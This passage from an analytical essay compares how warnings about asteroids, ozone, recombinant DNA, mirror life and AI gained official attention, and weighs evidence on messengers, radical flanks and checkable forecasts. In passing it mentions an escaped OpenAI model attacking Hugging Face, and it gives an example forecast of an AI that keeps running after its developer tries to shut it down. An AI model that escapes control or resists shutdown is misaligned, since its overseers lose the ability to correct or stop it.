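Seven cases are also far too few to measure what any one factor contributed. Six factors, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, most of which never occurred. But a single counterexample can show that a factor is not necessary or not sufficient. Changes within a case also help, because the evidence often stays much the same while something else varies.

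### Measurements that others could check

Asteroid researchers could point to craters on the Moon, and Jack Eddy could point to carbon-14 in tree rings. Both subjects had a poor reputation, but sceptics could examine the evidence themselves.

A concern can become respectable before anyone has measured the risk. Officials began to act on recombinant DNA and mirror life before anyone had measured harm from either, and nobody has yet made a mirror organism. The AI safety institutes also opened before anyone could measure the chance of losing control of AI. Measurements may matter more for people with a bad reputation, since officials will accept more on a trusted scientist's word. Even good measurements are not enough if they leave the main objection unanswered. Guy Callendar's temperature series was excellent, but it did not answer the physicists' objection that carbon dioxide already blocked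 all the radiation it could.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments suddenly take up a subject in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government makes action possible for a while, and someone has to join the streams before it closes. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, treats them as indispensable.

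Asteroids fit this account well. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were about to hit the Earth. Chapman writes that the study took place "in a political and cultural vacuum and led nowhere". The students had a proposal, but no official saw a problem for it to solve. In 1994 a comet hit Jupiter and Congress wanted a plan, but it came almost a year late, after control of the House had changed. When the next window opened in 1998, astronomers had a cheap survey ready.

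Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the size of a disaster did not determine the response. Earthquakes led to debate about preventing damage, because a community of seismologists and engineers was ready to explain what should change. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. The asteroid hazard was closer to the hurricane case. As late as 1998, Chapman complained that neither the federal emergency agency nor specialists in natural hazards took a serious interest in it.

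Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that the comet's impact on Jupiter gave the programme "significant impetus". But Congress had asked for its first asteroid study four years before the impact, so that first step did not depend on it. Landis and colleagues also count ten more objects that have struck Jupiter since, but none had a similar effect on policy. Those impacts were less spectacular, and the survey already existed by then.

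AI policy shows that governments can take up a technology without a focusing event. Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government collected between 2016 and 2020, and found little attention to focusing events. When such an event did occur, it helped more than just the people giving warnings. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that concentrated more power in the largest technology companies. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought that groups worried about advanced AI had seen the same opportunity and tried to achieve too much with it.

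A weakness of Kingdon's account is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because a law's success or failure can always be attributed to whether the streams met. It is more useful for explaining why good evidence can go unused for years even when nobody ridicules it.

### Insider messengers and the respectability cascade

The argument that AI could cause extinction gained ground in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed it. Concerns about recombinant DNA and mirror life gained recognition quickly, and insiders led both efforts from the beginning. But Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were insiders too, and no programme followed their warnings. Bill Joy's essay on self-copying machines got plenty of attention, but no government took up his proposal to give up the research. High standing gets a warning heard but does not ensure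 that anyone acts on it. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of evidence, because scientists with a lot to lose usually wait until they are fairly sure before they speak.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls one route to acceptance a "respectability cascade". His 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars* describes a view that many people hold but respectable people can't express. People who don't mind being outcasts say it openly first. Critics attack them, but they survive, which encourages slightly more respectable people to say the same. Each new supporter makes it safer for the next, until the view carries only a minor stigma.

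This resembles Timur Kuran's model, in which people wait until enough others have spoken, but in Alexander's version it matters who has spoken. A slightly bolder colleague might reassure a professor even if a hundred outcasts did not. The process can therefore stall if there is nobody between the outcasts and the more cautious professors.

Concern about AI risk seems to have become respectable as it was taken up by people who were harder to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky had no academic position to lose. Nick Bostrom had one, but in philosophy. Stuart Russell had written the standard textbook, though machine learning researchers could still dismiss him as a specialist in older methods. They could not say that about Geoffrey Hinton, and after he voiced his concern it was fairly safe for a prime minister to discuss extinction. However, AI was improving the whole time, so the same order would appear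 if nobody cared about respectability and cautious people were waiting for more evidence. Asteroid risk doesn't fit the pattern. A Harvard astronomer and a Nobel laureate were among the first to raise the subject, and the weapons scientists whose involvement was embarrassing came later.

A cascade can also make a term less respectable. Astral Codex Ten's *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* explains how a harmless word becomes a slur. Once people believe that only a bad group uses the word, everyone who minds the association stops using it, and the belief soon becomes true. Something like this may have happened to "AI safety" in Washington in 2025, when officials who dropped the phrase left it to people whom conservatives already distrusted.

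In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) sees respectability as a distraction and argues that most policymakers have never heard of the danger of superintelligence. Alfour has a stake in this argument, having designed a lobbying campaign for ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence. But it is plausible for many legislators, who can't be prejudiced against a movement they don't know exists. Ignorance is also easier to remedy than stigma.

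### Patrons and discredited allies

The best evidence that a patron inside government helps is the asteroid survey, which advanced while Congressman George Brown led the House science committee and stalled when his party lost the House. But patrons also choose subjects they expect to win support, so some of their success would have come anyway. A sympathetic politician is also not enough. Al Gore invited Drexler to testify in 1992 and became vice president months later, yet no feasibility study followed.

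A political leader's support seems to matter most before an institution exists. Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden had both left office by early 2025, but the AI institutes founded under them survived with new names. The institutes already had staff, budgets and published missions, so the new governments found it easier to redirect them than to close them.

Keeping away from discredited allies has the weakest record of the six factors. The cryobiologists did it most thoroughly, and nothing suggests that their by-law brought them more money or faster progress. Drexler left cryonics out of his technical book, but leading chemists still attacked him. Anthropic's attempts to distance itself from effective altruism did not stop the White House from using the connection against it. Asteroid researchers, by contrast, kept meeting Edward Teller, argued with him, and won him over to the telescope survey.

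A separate proposal for telescopes helped the astronomers, because a congressman could vote for it without voting for bombs in space, whatever he thought of the people who had met at Los Alamos. British officials are trying something similar with mirror molecules. At a roundtable in January 2025, experts asked regulators to distinguish single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs, from mirror organisms that could reproduce (UK government, 2025). That distinction would give chemists who make the drugs less reason to fight restrictions on the organisms.

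### A cheap first request

Of these histories, the asteroid survey comes closest to an experiment on whether price affects official support. The government did not fund the 1992 plan, at about $12 million a year, or the 1995 plan, at about $6 million. In 1998 NASA accepted a survey that cost about $3 million a year. According to Landis and colleagues, the agency could not afford to build a network of telescopes, so it modified existing ones that had little other use.

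Price was probably one of several reasons that concern about asteroids had become respectable by 1998. The evidence and the goal of finding kilometre-sized asteroids had hardly changed. But electronic detectors had made old telescopes much better, and that year there was a false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11 and two disaster films came out.

Starting a programme cheaply does not guarantee more funding later. After Congress told NASA in 2005 to find much smaller asteroids, the search got no new money for years. SpaceNews reported that the United States was spending $4 million a year on it, which the National Research Council considered insufficient. Officials could point to the existing programme as evidence that they had dealt with asteroids.

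A modest request can also make a warning sound insincere. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay by Nate Soares, describes a disagreement with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares asks why people who expect everyone to die would propose annual reporting requirements, and thinks listeners notice the mismatch. He admits that he and the friend each read the bill's reception as support for what they already believed. The objection is stronger for AI than for asteroids, because a telescope survey was the right first step against asteroids and nobody had to hide what they thought to ask for one.

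### Did respectable warnings move faster?

Officials set up programmes for ozone and recombinant DNA within about a year, but took seven to fifteen years to do so for asteroids, climate change and AI. The gap was smaller at later steps.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. It can then repeat the process, destroying tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

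In 1975 a federal task force reported on CFCs and the ozone layer, and Congress told NASA to study the upper atmosphere. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. A trade magazine for the aerosol industry had tried to taint the criticism by suggesting that the Soviet secret police were behind it. But officials were already familiar with the subject because Congress had recently paid for a large study of whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, and spray cans had easy substitutes.

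The treaty took much longer. Refrigerators were harder to change than deodorants, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. Then, in 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The discovery looks like a focusing event, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause when governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later denied that the treaty was a response to the hole, but it is hard to believe that the hole had no influence on the politicians at home. The treaty took 13 years from 1974, as long as the climate convention took after the Charney report, but the Montreal treaty was far stricter.

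Concerns about recombinant DNA gained official recognition faster. In 1973 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, and some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. The chairs of a scientific meeting published a letter about the danger that September, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee within months. In June 1976, after a conference at Asilomar in California, the NIH issued safety guidelines.

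No risk in the table had more convenient messengers. The scientists who gave the warning also did the experiments, so they could start a pause without asking anyone. The NIH paid for much of the work and could impose rules without a new law. The scientists also had an interest in mild rules, since Congress might have written harsher ones. Their warning got the quickest response, but the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years.

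### Mirror life

Mirror life is the most recent case. Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts, while a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Such a bacterium might spread with little to stop it, because immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and predators digest bacteria with enzymes that fit only the usual shape. The same property attracts drug developers. BBC Science Focus notes that mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response.

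In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause catastrophic harm. Within weeks, the Congressional Research Service published *Mirror Life*, a briefing for Congress. In 2025 UNESCO's ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The WHO (2026) published its own questions and answers in February 2026.

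The strongest step came nineteen months after the warning, when a footnote in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover research funded only by private money, and Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has banned mirror life by law.

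A warning can evidently gain official attention even if it sounds outlandish. Mirror life is at least as odd an idea as a machine that refuses to be switched off, and *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) opens with the mirror universes of science fiction. But prominent biologists brought the concern to officials before most people had seen a film about it, whereas *The Terminator* had been famous for decades when Hinton warned about AI.

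Other circumstances also made it easier for concerns about mirror bacteria to become respectable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nobody has made mirror bacteria, that they are probably at least ten years away, and that they appear to have few benefits. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. No company loses sales if governments forbid them. AI companies, by contrast, were earning billions of dollars by the time officials considered slowing them down.

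Officials also had existing rules they could extend. The Congressional Research Service traces these from the guidelines on recombinant DNA, through a pause that flu researchers imposed on themselves in 2012, to federal policies on research that makes germs more dangerous. President Trump ordered a stricter version in 2025, after years of argument over whether covid had come from a laboratory. In Kingdon's terms, that argument opened a policy window, which was then used to address mirror life as well. The suspicion of a laboratory leak, which many scientists had once refused to discuss, therefore probably sped up action on a danger unrelated to covid.

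The connection may prove awkward if scientists come to despise the wider policy, because they may then think less of the footnote too. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a microbiologists' society that expects the policy to weaken the country's defences against disease. In an article carried by Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the rules could turn out both too lax and too strict.

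Not all scientists accept the warning. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* endorses an argument by Alexander Titus that people predicted disaster from recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells, but that only the benefits arrived. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the next prediction. The argument is less persuasive for recombinant DNA, because researchers took precautions and nobody knows exactly what would have happened without them.

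### Alarms that gained little scientific support

Officials answered some alarms that never became respectable. Before the Large Hadron Collider started near Geneva in 2008, a few people feared it would make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in a federal court in Hawaii, which dismissed the case. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, had already published a safety study in 2003 and published another in 2008.

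The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. These collisions are equivalent to running the collider's experiment at least a hundred thousand times. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a head-on collision might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars. Both are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, yet astronomers see very old stars of these kinds that are still intact.

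Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford pointed out in 2010 that a safety argument may itself contain a mistake. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand were this argument flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Ord and his colleagues did not claim that the collider was dangerous. Their point is a good reason to have several independent arguments, as CERN did, and to publish them so that critics can look for errors.

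Power lines took longer to deal with. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were two or three times as likely as other children to have lived near wires carrying high currents. They had not measured the magnetic fields in the homes, and they knew which homes belonged to the sick children when they classified the wiring. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported on the subject in 1989, and in 1992 Congress set up a research programme that cost tens of millions of dollars. In 1999 the institute in charge of the health research concluded that the evidence for a hazard was weak.

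A little doubt remains about whether magnetic fields in the home are harmless. Pooled studies found about twice the usual rate of childhood leukaemia in the small number of homes with the strongest fields, and in 2002 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed such fields as "possibly carcinogenic". But nobody has found a mechanism, and animal experiments mostly found no effect.

Concern about power lines led to a research programme after 13 years. Concern about asteroids took 15 years to do the same, although the evidence was much better. Frightened parents lived in every congressional district, and no one laughed at them for worrying about power lines. So a delay of that length does not in itself show reputational contamination, nor does a quick response show that a warning was sound.

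### Why vindicated warnings mislead

Suppose officials hear 100 warnings from disreputable sources over several decades and ignore them all, and five turn out to be correct. The books about these warnings will cover only those five. A reader of those books will conclude that officials are always wrong to dismiss cranks, when these officials were right 95 times.

Whether those five mistakes matter more than the 95 correct dismissals depends on how much it would have cost to respond to the warnings. If a basic inquiry costs $1 million, examining all 100 warnings costs $100 million, or $20 million for each real danger. That is worth spending if even one of them could kill thousands of people. If officials had instead imposed a rule costing $1 billion in response to every warning, they would have wasted $95 billion on dangers that did not exist. These numbers are invented, but the difference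 in cost between an inquiry and a rule is realistic. Selection bias weakens the case for acting on disreputable warnings a lot, but it weakens the case for investigating them much less.

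## What does the record imply for communicating AI risk?

Someone who wants officials to look into AI risk has to decide who should speak, how bluntly, and whether to mention extinction. Experiments help with some of these choices, though many studied climate or animal-rights campaigns. Only history or argument can inform the other choices.

### Who should speak?

Researchers have tested the effects of different messages about AI far more often than the effects of different messengers. No large published experiment seems to have kept an AI warning the same and changed only the speaker. Such an experiment would be easy to run, with about 700 people for each speaker giving it a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Thürmer and colleagues found that a scientist who attended rallies lost that much in perceived competence.

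The best experiment on lawmakers varied the content of emails about AI policy. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who reported the results in 2023, arranged for some 7,300 US state legislators to receive the emails. Adding either a story or expert information increased engagement, such as clicking on links, by about 30% over a plain email. So stories, as well as technical expertise, can get legislators' attention even on a technical subject. But clicking on a link doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and the emails were not about extinction.

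Lawmakers also listen to voters. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI models, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support. PauseAI has an interest in this story because it recruits the public, but an experiment supports the general point. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some New Mexico legislators survey results showing their constituents' views on a spending plan, and those legislators then voted more in line with their districts than the others did.

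AI scientists are not ideal messengers for the public. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that, between 2023 and 2025, a national panel of American adults thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed that AI research was having unintended consequences. That belief might make people distrust an AI scientist who offers reassurance more than one who gives a warning, but the study did not test this. Opinions of AI scientists depended less on politics than opinions of climate scientists did.

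History supports relying on insiders to warn about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. People seldom give up a good job to spread a claim they think is false, so a warning is better evidence when the speaker gave something up to make it than when it brings in donations. The head of an AI company is a weaker witness than Hinton or Coxon, because regulation might hurt the company's smaller rivals more. For a hostile audience, someone from its own side may be even more persuasive than an insider. Videos of conservatives and evangelical Christians raised Republicans' belief in climate change by several percentage points, and there is no obvious obstacle to using the same approach with AI.

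### Do extreme advocates help or hurt?

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he was carrying a manifesto in favour of killing AI executives, and that he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a nonviolent protest by 22-year-old Elliot Callender, who on 2 December was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

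Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might discredit the moderates by association, or make them look reasonable by comparison.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, mostly because they identified with it less. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

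Two of the same researchers then studied how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 1,116 Americans read about two animal-rights groups. The second group was always the same peaceful one. The first varied in its tactics (holding marches, or blocking traffic and throwing animal blood over delivery trucks) and in its goal (better farms, or a complete end to eating animals). A second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for two climate groups.

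Violent or destructive tactics by the first group slightly increased support for the second, peaceful group. Support for the peaceful animal-rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and support for the peaceful climate group rose from 69 to 73 out of 100. Both are increases of about 0.14 standard deviations. The first group's demands made no significant difference to support for the second. Unlike the earlier experiments, these found no loss of support for the wider cause.

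The finding about demands matters for AI because most of the movement's extremists are extreme in their demands rather than their tactics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, wants a worldwide halt but has not blocked roads. These experiments give no reason to think that his demands make a mild bill more popular with the public, though they did not include legislators, who may bargain differently.

Simpson and colleagues also note that their design favoured a contrast, since people read about the two groups one after the other. They expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the moderates and radicals are the same people. The 2026 campaign against effective altruism tried to persuade the public of this.

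The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the blockade. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew the most also tended to warm to Friends of the Earth the most.

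A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and anyone who followed it in the news could have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab, which ran the surveys, replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then also have been correlated with support for climate policies, and it was not. If anything, people who already disliked Friends of the Earth became a little less favourable to those policies as they heard more about the blockades, though this trend was weak.

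Other studies give mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that a violent group helped the moderates in a British experiment, while in an American one the contrast hurt the violent group without helping the moderates. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 225,121 reader comments on German news sites. In weeks when the road-blocking group Last Generation got more coverage, comments about the peaceful Fridays for Future became friendlier on left-leaning sites and more hostile on right-leaning ones, but neither change lasted.

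None of these studies was about AI, and the benefit to moderates probably carries over poorly because it depends on people being able to tell moderates from radicals. Most Britons know Friends of the Earth, but few Americans could name a moderate AI safety organisation, so an attack on an executive's house may be the first they hear of the movement. Moderates therefore have practical as well as moral reasons to condemn violence quickly. A hunger strike harms nobody else and blocks nothing, so the penalty that Feinberg and colleagues measured may not apply to it.

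### How frank should a warning be?

In a 2014 essay, Peter Wildeford, an early effective altruist, advised readers to spend their limited "weirdness points" wisely. He argued that listeners put up with one strange opinion from an otherwise ordinary person but dismiss someone who has five. He suggested dressing normally, choosing the one unusual cause that matters most, and asking for a moderate version of a radical policy when that would achieve nearly as much.

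In 2025, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued nearly the opposite about AI. He thinks listeners will treat the fear of extinction as embarrassing if speakers act as though it is, and are more likely to take it seriously if speakers describe it as an obvious and serious problem. His evidence included endorsements of his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from former national security officials and from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. But people who disliked the book would not have endorsed it, so the endorsements show only that a blunt warning doesn't put off every respectable reader.

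Old psychology experiments partly support both Wildeford and Soares. In 1960 Edwin Hollander put a confederate who was good at the task into small groups of students. When the confederate broke the group's rules, he had more influence if he had followed them at first, which fits Wildeford's idea of a budget. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, each including two confederates who called the slides green. When the confederates always said "green", the others said it in about 8% of their answers. When the confederates sometimes said "blue", this fell to about 1%. That favours Soares, since a minority that hedged had almost no influence. But the students had nothing to lose by naming a colour, unlike a legislator deciding whom to be seen with.

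The two positions are partly compatible. A speaker can leave out shrimp welfare and digital minds, which the White House memo of 2026 used against effective altruists, and still say plainly that AI could kill everyone. The main disagreement is over whether to soften the claim about AI. If Wildeford is right, a legislator who hears about "serious risks" should be more willing to meet the speaker again than one who hears about extinction. If Soares is right, the blunt version should do at least as well, and a blunt warning with a trivial request should do worst.

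A randomised trial could compare mild and blunt warnings about AI risk. Half the legislators would hear the mild warning and half the blunt one, from the same speakers. Within each half, some would get a request proportionate to the warning and others a token request. The researchers would then record what each legislator believed, whether the office agreed to another meeting, and what the legislator and staff thought of the speaker six months later. Congress has only 535 members, so the more than 7,000 state legislators would make a better sample.

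The historical record is ambiguous about whether stark warnings work better than mild ones. The mild open letter of 2015 was easy to overlook. The 2023 statement on extinction got officials' attention, but it also had far more eminent backers at its launch.

Softening a warning also makes it less informative, regardless of how anyone reacts. An official who hears only that AI "poses challenges" cannot tell how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is. The most defensible course is to state one's actual probability, keep unrelated opinions out of the meeting, and say so if the request is only a first step. Presenting a small request openly as a first step avoids the mismatch Soares complains about.

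### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics agree that warnings about extinction distract from biased software, fraud and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether they distract ordinary readers.

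The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third made all three ratings. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. Because the researchers tested many hypotheses, they adjusted the results to account for chance findings.

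| Rating | Study | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| How much present harms would matter (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | 3 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fifth row supports the critics, and the larger third study did not reproduce that result. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is a weak test of the effect of years of coverage, but on this evidence, new fears about AI add to existing ones more than they displace them.

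Critics can reply that governments, unlike newspaper readers, have fixed budgets and crowded timetables. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the evidence, noting that the experiments do not settle what happens to official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered extreme dangers and only one covered harms to democracy, rights and fairness.

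But other evidence from the same year suggests that the extinction warnings did not distract institutions from present harms. President Biden's order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophe. In August the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported. Nobody knows what officials would have done about present harms without the extinction warnings, so whether the warnings distracted institutions remains unsettled.

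Even if warnings about extinction take some attention, they may deserve it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price replied to the *Nature* editorial that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A committee of Britain's House of Lords seems to have partly accepted this argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but also said nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

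Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communicators should lead with present harms, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction with their daily lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign groups and a political consultancy. Coxon's blunt post, which followed none of this advice, spread widely the following year.

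Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a compromise. The firm showed messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions. It recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped model, and only then turning to future catastrophe. All four groups responded well, but focus groups are small and cannot show that this order works better than another. Starting with current problems also carries a risk, because someone who opposes AI over electricity bills may lose interest once the bills fall, and an official who accepts a warning because of children's use of chatbots will probably write rules about chatbots.

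### Forecasts that others can check

Failed alarms do measurable harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter. British meteorologists' reputation also suffered when a dry spell predicted for Africa in the 1930s never came.

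People who warn about AI have mostly avoided false alarms by not giving dates. The extinction statement of 2023 has none. Hinton said that year that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043. Vagueness protects forecasters, but listeners never learn how accurate they are, and critics can accuse the whole field of raising false alarms without pointing to a wrong prediction.

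Stating a probability helps with both problems. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt roads against ice, with advice based on forecasts that were sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to their decisions. Adding the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more and make better decisions. Astronomers do something similar with the Torino scale, and say beforehand that most asteroids that first cause alarm will turn out to be harmless.

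A forecaster's probabilities can be tested only over a series of warnings. If someone gives 20 unrelated warnings a 10% chance each, about two should come true, but there is a 12% chance that none will, so 20 misses prove little. The chance of 50 misses in a row is about 0.5%, so after that many, listeners can reasonably conclude that the forecaster's probabilities are too high.

Extinction itself is useless as a test, since nobody would be left to mark the forecast. The forecaster has to name something that should happen earlier. Take a typical warning: "AI is slipping out of our control and could soon cause a catastrophe." Nobody could say when this had failed. A version that others can check might read:

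"I think there is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will keep running for a week on outside computers after its developer has tried to shut it down. I will count this only if the British or American government's AI institute confirms it. I now put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10%, and I will raise that to about 20% if there is such an incident or lower it to about 6% if there isn't."

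The last two numbers come from Bayes' theorem. The forecaster must believe that the incident is more likely if a catastrophe is on the way, say 60% against 27% if it is not. With a 10% starting chance of catastrophe, the overall chance of the incident is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.27, or about 30%. If the incident happens, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. If it does not, the chance falls to 0.04 / 0.70, or just under 6%. The inputs here are invented, but a real forecaster could supply their own, and a sceptic could then say which one was wrong.

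The rewritten warning is duller than the original and is unlikely to make a newspaper's front page. It is better suited to a briefing or testimony, introduced by a plain sentence. A speaker who uses it also commits to admitting a mistake in public, which many advocates will find harder than doing the arithmetic.

### Movements, funders and names

Anyone who has taken money from an effective altruist foundation has to decide whether to say so. Opponents will probably find out anyway. Johnston describes long threads on X that "exposed" who funds people who warn about AI, though much of this information was already public.

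Some experimental evidence supports disclosing damaging information before an opponent does. Kipling Williams and colleagues (1993) gave mock jurors a trial in which the defendant had previous convictions. Jurors were less likely to find him guilty if his own lawyer brought up the convictions than if the prosecutor did. The historical evidence is consistent with this. Disclosing Peter Daszak's ties to the Wuhan laboratory in the February 2020 *Lancet* statement would have weakened it, but the ties did more damage when they came out later, because readers then also wondered why he had left them out. Some people will stop listening once they hear the funder's name, but disclosure at least lets the speaker explain what the funder could and could not control.

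Groups find it harder to distance themselves from their backers than to disclose their ties, as Anthropic found. A group that wants to be independent could refuse to let any one donor supply most of its budget, or pay critics to check its main findings. Paying critics would do more good, because an independent check gives listeners new evidence about the risk, whereas limiting each donor's share only removes a reason for doubt.

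Renaming has a mixed record. The Singularity Institute and Britain's AI Safety Institute both dropped an awkward word from their names, and the British institute carried on with much of its work. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* suggests that Last Generation's new name, New Generation, could help it escape a fixed public image, but describes the new name as part of a real change of strategy. If the organisation, its funders and its aims stay the same, a new name gives opponents something else to expose. Nobody has tested renaming on AI groups, so the case for and against it rests on a handful of examples.

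### What officials can do

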